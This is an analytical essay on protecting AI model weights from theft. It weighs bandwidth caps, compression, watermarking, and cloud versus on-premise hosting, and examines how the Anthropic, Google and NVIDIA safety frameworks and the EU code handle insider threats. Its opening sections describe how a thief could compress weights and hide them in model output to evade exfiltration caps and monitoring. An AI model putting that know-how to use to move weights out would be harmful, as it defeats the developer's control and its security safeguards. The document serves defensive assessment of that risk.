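A developer can cap how fast data leaves the machines that serve a model. Text answers are tiny compared with the weights, so the cap can be low enough to make sending the weights very slow. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this protection remains if the thief compresses the weights first. The paper assumes a remote thief who can already read the weights on the server but has to hide them in the model's ordinary output, and it explicitly excludes a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive.

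A thief can compress a model much further than a company that needs it to keep running efficiently, and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights by a factor of about 16, and its score on a standard knowledge test after repair was 54.9 per cent, down only slightly from 56.5. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at the strongest compression they tried on it, though they also gave it far less repair training. They found signs that larger models compress more easily, but did not test the abilities of a large model after compressing it. They also calculated, from assumed traffic, that compression could cut the time needed to steal a model the size of GPT-4 from months to days.

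Moderate compression makes a bandwidth cap less effective because it shortens the transfer. At one megabit per second, a 500-gigabyte copy of the weights takes about 46 days to transfer. If monitoring had a 1 per cent chance of catching the thief on any given day (an invented figure), the chance of catching him before he finished would be about 37 per cent. If he compressed the copy to 125 gigabytes, the transfer would take less than 12 days and the chance of catching him would fall to about 11 per cent.

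These figures don't apply to a technician who copies the weights to a portable drive and walks out. Either copy fits in his pocket, and the cap doesn't slow him down, though locked ports, searches and a rule against working alone might. An assessor can therefore give credit for a cap in the records of people who have to send the weights over the network, but should leave DET unchanged for anyone who can attach storage and leave with it.

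The cap also has to be out of the thief's control. A cloud provider runs the network around its machines, so an executive there who can order a theft may also be able to order an exception to the cap. With on-premise hosting, the customer controls the network in its own building.

Brown and colleagues consider hidden watermarks in the weights the most promising defence they tested. A watermark can record the time and the data centre, so a developer could mark each site's copy differently and trace a leaked copy to its site, even if the thief used a drive. This could improve DET from NO to AFTER at a disconnected customer site, but only if the developer obtains the stolen weights, which may never happen if the thief runs the model privately. Brown and colleagues found that the watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

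### How the ranking changes with the attacker

No hosting arrangement is safest against every attacker. The ranks below are judgements, where 1 is the lowest risk. They assume no hardware isolation and a customer site with no outside connection.

| Attacker | Developer-owned | Cloud | Customer on-premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bribed technician | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cloud provider's executive | Joint 1 | 3 | Joint 1 |
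| Hostile customer | Joint 1 | Joint 1 | 3 |

The remote criminal belongs to a syndicate of the kind RAND puts in its third class of attacker, but here he works only over the internet, so he can't reach the disconnected site. The cloud ranks as safer than the developer's own site, assuming the developer is fairly new to running data centres. For a developer with Google's experience, that order could easily reverse.

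If the criminal bribes a technician instead, disconnection no longer helps. The developer's site is then the safest because the developer can vet and watch its technicians. The customer's site is the least safe because staff there are more likely to have both the machine and the keys, and the developer would probably not find out about the theft.

This part of the ranking depends heavily on the number of customers. The invented register for a cloud-hosted copy listed 900 technicians. Suppose that ten people can touch the machine at each customer site, and that a briber has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of getting the weights through any one of these people or technicians. The yearly risk is then about 0.9 per cent for the cloud copy and 0.01 per cent for one customer site, so the two risks are equal at 90 sites. A developer that supplies only Los Alamos might therefore face less risk from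 bribery than one that uses a cloud, while a developer that supplies hundreds of banks would face more. Extra cloud regions also increase the risk because they add people who could be bribed.

Cloud hosting is the riskiest arrangement for the weights if the threat is an executive at the cloud provider, who can direct operators and technicians to act together. The other arrangements remove this threat unless the provider also supplies or operates the customer's machine. They don't remove the threat from the developer's own executives, who can access the original copy wherever else the model runs.

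A hostile customer can only query a model hosted in the cloud or at the developer's site. If the model is hosted on the customer's own premises, the customer has the machine and as much time as it likes, with no outsider watching. Driggers told VentureBeat that Cirrascale could supply Gemini in smaller countries where Google has no cloud data centres. A government there could also order the customer's staff to cooperate in a theft, whatever the licence says.

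Isolation with developer-held keys does the most to narrow the gap in risk between the cloud and the developer's own site, because the provider's technician or executive must defeat the hardware to steal the weights. A developer worried mainly about its cloud provider should therefore probably try isolation before building a data centre. Isolation also prevents easy theft by a hostile customer hosting the weights, but the hardware is easier to attack on the customer's premises than in a guarded cloud data centre. If the customer is the main concern, keeping the weights off its premises is safer.

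### Common errors

Some mistakes are easy to make in these comparisons:

- Counting a disconnected network as protection from insiders. Banasik and Byrd (2024), in *Defending sovereign workloads*, warn that air-gapped clouds still face insider threats, physical compromise and malware planted in hardware. They manage Google's own air-gapped product, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem. A site that receives its updates on portable drives also has staff who routinely carry storage through the door.
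- Mistaking protection for the customer's data for protection of the weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes confidential computing in Google Distributed Cloud as a way to keep sensitive data encrypted during processing, and lists audit logs among the things customers gain. Logs held by the customer can help catch a dishonest employee, but they are little use to a developer whose customer is the thief. NVIDIA says that the technology protects the model's owner too, and an assessor should ask for separate evidence of that.
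- Treating all on-premise products alike. NVIDIA also offers software for running open models at a customer's site, including an air-gapped one, "under your full control". That is harmless when anyone can download the weights. For a closed model, full control would include the ability to copy it.
- Forgetting the copies that remain. A developer that moves its public service from a cloud to its own building still has a cloud copy until someone deletes it, along with any backups.
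- Adding up the ranks. In the table above, they come to 6 for developer-owned hosting and 8 for each of the others, but the total treats a bribed technician and a hostile customer as equally likely. A developer with no on-premise customers can ignore the last row, and one that rents no cloud machines can ignore the row for the provider's executive.

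## Hosting and insiders in frontier AI safety frameworks

The choice of host determines who can take a model's weights, and the safest host depends on the attacker. AI companies could account for this in their frontier AI safety frameworks, the safety rules that most leading developers publish. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and the protections it plans to apply once a model has them.

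No published framework appears to score cloud and on-premise hosting separately. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) do not. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a numerical method for NVIDIA, but it does not score them separately either. The same seems to be true of the frameworks from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi company G42, though this is provisional. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so an assessor should check the edition in force.

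Anthropic and Google recommend security for a model based on what tests show it can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The recommendation doesn't change when a copy of the model moves from the developer's data centre to a bank's own servers, even though different people can now reach the copy. NVIDIA's method can produce different scores for the two sites, but only if the assessor supplies the judgements about hosting.

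### NVIDIA's two scores

NVIDIA said in August 2025 that it was not developing frontier models, but explained how its existing method would apply to one. The first of the method's two stages scores a model from 1 to 5 on each of intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and uses the highest score. For intended use, software for shops scores 1, software for hospitals 3 and software for defence 4. A model with a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" scores 5 wherever it is used.

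This first score determines who has to approve the product. At 4, the head of a business unit must sign off a detailed risk assessment. At 5, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must do so. Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score, but engineers can bring a 5 down to a 4 by using technical controls to restrict the model to the conditions in which they tested it. At this first stage, a general-purpose frontier model starts at 5 whether it is hosted in a cloud or in a customer's building.

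In the second stage, each hazard gets a score from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
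| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

Simkin and colleagues list four hazards for frontier models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. They do not list weight theft, so the scores below are illustrative, and every value is a judgement.

Theft is permanent (2) because nobody can recall the copy. It is instantaneous (2) because the developer loses control as soon as the copy leaves. It is localised (0.5) because the assessor knows which machines hold the weights. These three values are the same at a host that the developer monitors and at a customer's site. This example assumes that theft at the monitored host has a very low frequency (1) and is hard to detect (1). It assumes that theft at the customer's site has a low frequency (2) and counts as a latent fault (2), since the developer might never find out.

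- Developer-monitored host: 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 0.5) = 6
- Customer's site: 2 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 0.5) = 20

The customer's site scores more than three times as high. Most of the gap comes from the frequency value, which is also the hardest to justify.

| Frequency | Developer-monitored host | Customer's site |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (1) | 6 | 10 |
| Low (2) | 12 | 20 |
| Medium (3) | 18 | 30 |
| High (4) | 24 | 40 |

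A second assessor might know that the customer is a nuclear laboratory with a few well-vetted administrators, and that the developer has just hired hundreds of people. She rates the frequency as very low for the customer and low for the developer. The customer's host now scores 10 and the developer's 12, so the developer's looks worse. NVIDIA's table has no percentages for the four frequencies, so nobody can show that either assessor chose wrongly. Moving from very low to low also doubles the score, though the real chance of theft might be ten times higher or only a few per cent higher.

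NVIDIA's hazard formula has no term for the size of the harm. Severity consists of how long a hazard lasts and how quickly it begins, so the theft of a small translation model and the theft of a frontier model could both score 20. The first-stage score distinguishes the two models, but NVIDIA uses it to decide who approves the assessment and doesn't multiply it into the hazard score. An assessor who uses the formula for weight theft should report both scores.

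Simkin and colleagues say that the exact quantity of an individual risk gives little insight, and that comparisons across models and hazards are more useful. On that reading, the scores of 6 and 20 show only that the customer's site is worse on the first assessor's judgements.

Their worked example mistakenly gives disinformation an initial score of 49, which is impossible under the table. Each bracket in the formula can equal only 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 4, the two brackets would have to multiply to 12.25, but no possible product lies between 12 and 16. With a frequency of 3, the highest possible score is 48. The nearest possible scores on either side of 49 are therefore 48 and 64.

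The example then adds three safeguards (blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark), which lower the score to 5. If the starting score was meant to be 48, it can fall to 5 only if the frequency drops from the highest value to the lowest, and blocking prompts would have to account for nearly all of that drop. The example is only a template and the slip is minor, but it shows how much a large reduction can depend on one generous judgement about frequency.

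NVIDIA comes closest to addressing hosting when it distinguishes between models that customers download and models that it serves over the web. Simkin and colleagues note that a developer has fewer ways to limit harm once a model is available for download. Their concern there is misuse by customers who are entitled to the files. To address theft, they say that NVIDIA would initially restrict access to the weights of a model with frontier capabilities to "essential personnel", but they do not specify how many people that would be.

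### Google's security levels

Google uses levels instead of numerical scores. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody took precautions, and recommends a security level for each. The security levels follow RAND's, with one addition.

| Critical capability | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
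| Helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ |
| Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | 2+ |
| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | 3 |
| Can fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at a comparable cost | 4 |

Google adds a level 2+ because RAND does not aim to stop insiders until level 3. The new level takes RAND's level 2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments. Examples include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, and staff who can respond to an attack at any hour. At level 3, Google may add measures that stop any one person from reaching the weights alone. At level 4, it may isolate the weights further and strengthen its data centres.

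Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not RAND's lists of concrete measures. RAND's list for level 4 includes confidential computing, the measure that does most to restrain a host operator's staff. A model at Google's level 4 might be protected by something else, so an assessor can't tell from the level alone whether it has confidential computing.

Google stops at level 2+ for weapons because, in its view, the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft. It judges them weaker than RAND's third class of attacker. That comparison works for an amateur who wants a weapon and tries to break in, but less well for insiders, whom RAND also puts in the third class, because a technician with no interest in weapons could sell the weights to someone who wants a weapon. Level 2+ does include measures against insiders, so the weakness is more in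 Google's argument than in the measures it lists.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends only 2+, arguing that automated defence and changes in society's behaviour would limit the damage, and that tighter security would slow innovation.

#### Matching other developers

A model can pass Google's review without meeting the recommended security level. Google accepts a different level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with similar capabilities or risks. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

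Suppose a Google model has substantially accelerated AI progress, which calls for level 3 security, while two rivals protect equally capable models at level 2. Google could judge level 2 adequate for its own model. This reasoning has some merit, because stronger security at Google prevents little harm to the world if a thief can get an equally good model from a less secure rival.

But this assumes that the thief can choose a target. A crime syndicate working over the internet can attack the developer with the weakest security, but a bribed administrator can take only the weights he can reach. If those are Google's, a rival's poor security doesn't help him. Extra protection at Google therefore still prevents insider thefts, even if its rivals do nothing.

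The test also requires information that Google may not have, since companies publish little about how they protect their weights. If every developer used the test, all of them could stay at the level of the least careful one. Google acknowledges part of the problem when it says its recommendations will be effective only if the whole field applies them.

Google may have to do less if a competitor's security is poor, but Anthropic's comparison with competitors can require it to do more. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to matching or exceeding their overall protection, and to delaying development until it does.

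#### Private deployments

Google's framework has no separate security level for versions of Gemini that run on customers' premises. Google does consider the scale of a deployment when it reviews misuse, and says that small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than public ones. This is reasonable for misuse, because fewer people can ask the model for help with a weapon.

For theft, the order of risk could be reversed. A private deployment on rented cloud machines may not add anyone who could reach the weights, whereas one on the customer's premises adds the customer's administrators. An assessor who reads that a deployment is low-risk should ask whether Google based that on who uses the model or on who runs the machine.

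### Anthropic's clause on partners' data centres

Anthropic once had a rule about hosting. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set four criteria for its ASL-3 Security Standard:

1. Anthropic had to identify the likely attackers and the ways they might reach the weights.
2. It had to follow established security frameworks, which it expected to take about 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.
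3. It had to plan audits, including tests by independent experts.
4. It had to document how its models would meet the other three criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment".

The fourth criterion held cloud hosting and any deployment on a customer's premises to the same standard as Anthropic's own data centres. For a model hosted in Amazon's data centre, for example, Anthropic's only extra duty was to document how that copy would meet the standard. The same clause appeared in the rules on misuse, so Anthropic also had to explain how filters and monitoring would work on a partner's systems.

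Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or, failing that, delete the weights. Its explanation of how it met the standard was to go in a report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would share it with the board. Anthropic promised to publish key materials with sensitive details removed, so outsiders could know that the clause existed without learning how any cloud provider satisfied it. The standard's exclusions, including the one for sophisticated insiders, also applied to the clause.

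Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version has no clause on third-party environments. Three main parts replace the old standards. The first is a table that lists recommendations for the whole industry next to what Anthropic plans to do by itself. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The third is a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic also says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it describes as including "a number of noteworthy security controls".

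Information about hosting would now belong in the Risk Reports, where Anthropic has to describe the security measures for each model that a report covers and discuss how effective they are. But Anthropic may leave some information out of the public version, and one example it gives is details about "organizations with whom we work". That could easily include its arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

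Some checks remain. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report. Outside reviewers can see a nearly complete version, and Anthropic must use at least one such reviewer when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits something important. A reviewer could say whether the protections cover a cloud provider's operators without revealing how the protections work.

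METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in 2026. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. The review gives readers much better evidence about automated AI research than the public report alone. Anthropic covers weight security in a different part of the August report, so the review is not evidence about theft by a cloud provider's staff.

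### What changed when Anthropic reached a threshold

The difference between the two versions mattered in practice in November 2026. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. On 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

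Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended prospectus, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The company said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the declaration, said that this particular model had probably not met the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

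Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for models that could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems. Models that reached it would have needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was to protect the weights against states. In version 3.4, Anthropic says the new threshold calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Like its recommendation on malicious insiders, this is advice to the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Its own plan includes ambitious research on security.

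Anthropic's reason is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer stops to improve its security while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. This is a serious argument against pausing, but a weaker one for leaving a company's own security target open, since a developer can keep training models and still say which attackers it means to stop.

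On 30 November, Anthropic announced it would postpone its next model by at least six weeks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January, partly to better protect its weights, and that dozens of employees moved from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the decision precautionary and said no incident had prompted it. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

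A six-week delay is expensive, and it is better evidence of effort than a sentence in a policy. But Amodei decides whether the work is good enough. He would also have made the final decision under version 2.2, but against written criteria that included partners' data centres.

### The European security goal

A developer that signs the European Union's code of practice must define a security goal stating which attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include both insiders and non-state outside attackers. The developer must then apply protections that meet the goal. The code lists measures for this, but the developer may substitute others that achieve the same objective.

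The code has no scores and sets no separate goal for cloud or on-premise hosting. It helps an assessor because it starts from the attacker. An assessor who reads a developer's goal can ask whether "insiders" includes the cloud provider's operators, then check the answer against the register of access. A developer would also find it hard to reconcile such a goal with version 2.2's exclusion of sophisticated insiders.

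Google now names much the same groups, and writes in its changelog that it introduced level 2+ "to protect against non-state actors and insider threats". Google doesn't attribute the change to the code, and it may have had other reasons. But a developer that has to satisfy European rules has little to gain from a framework that ignores insiders.

### The argument over broad wording

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18 per cent. The grades cover what the companies wrote about managing risk in general, not how well they guard their weights, because a company with excellent security could publish very little about it. The low scores suggest that an assessor will seldom find answers in the published text to specific questions, such as who holds the keys at a partner's site.

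Developers defend broad wording partly because it is flexible. Anthropic says that it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future models, and Google expects the measures at each level to change substantially as research advances. Simkin and colleagues add that NVIDIA has too many kinds of models and uses to prescribe the same controls for all of them. The history of hardware isolation supports the case for flexibility. By October 2025, researchers had broken into several enclaves with cheap equipment, so a company that had promised a particular enclave early that year would have been committed to a weaker protection.

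Developers can also justify keeping the details of their security secret. A detailed account of locks, alarms and staffing would help a thief, and contracts with cloud providers may forbid a developer to publish one. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports for both reasons.

Critics reply that broad wording leaves the public with nothing to enforce. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He welcomed its recommendations on insiders and on RAND's level 4, but objected that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so readers have to rely on trust. He also cited the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who argued that voluntary self-regulation will largely have failed if Anthropic does not meet the rules it recommends to everyone.

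The record of changes gives this criticism some support. In its list of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) describes the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders as "a minor revision" to a footnote. Six months later, Habryka and Karnofsky were arguing over whether that footnote covered a few dozen people or a few thousand. Flexible wording lets a company strengthen its protections quickly, but it can also make a large change in scope look like a small edit.

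The need for secrecy justifies withholding some details, but not all of them. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for its ASL-3 security that went well beyond the policy itself. They included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, granting temporary rather than permanent permissions, and using fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic said it had weighed openness against the need to protect sensitive details. Stating whether it plans for attacks by the cloud provider's operators would reveal far less than those plans did.

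In the current policy, Anthropic explains that it has replaced lists of controls with a focus on the argument a developer should make and "what sorts of actors it should address". A cloud provider's operators and a customer's administrators are two such sorts of actors. Anthropic could state in one sentence whether each is in scope and still be free to choose its security controls.
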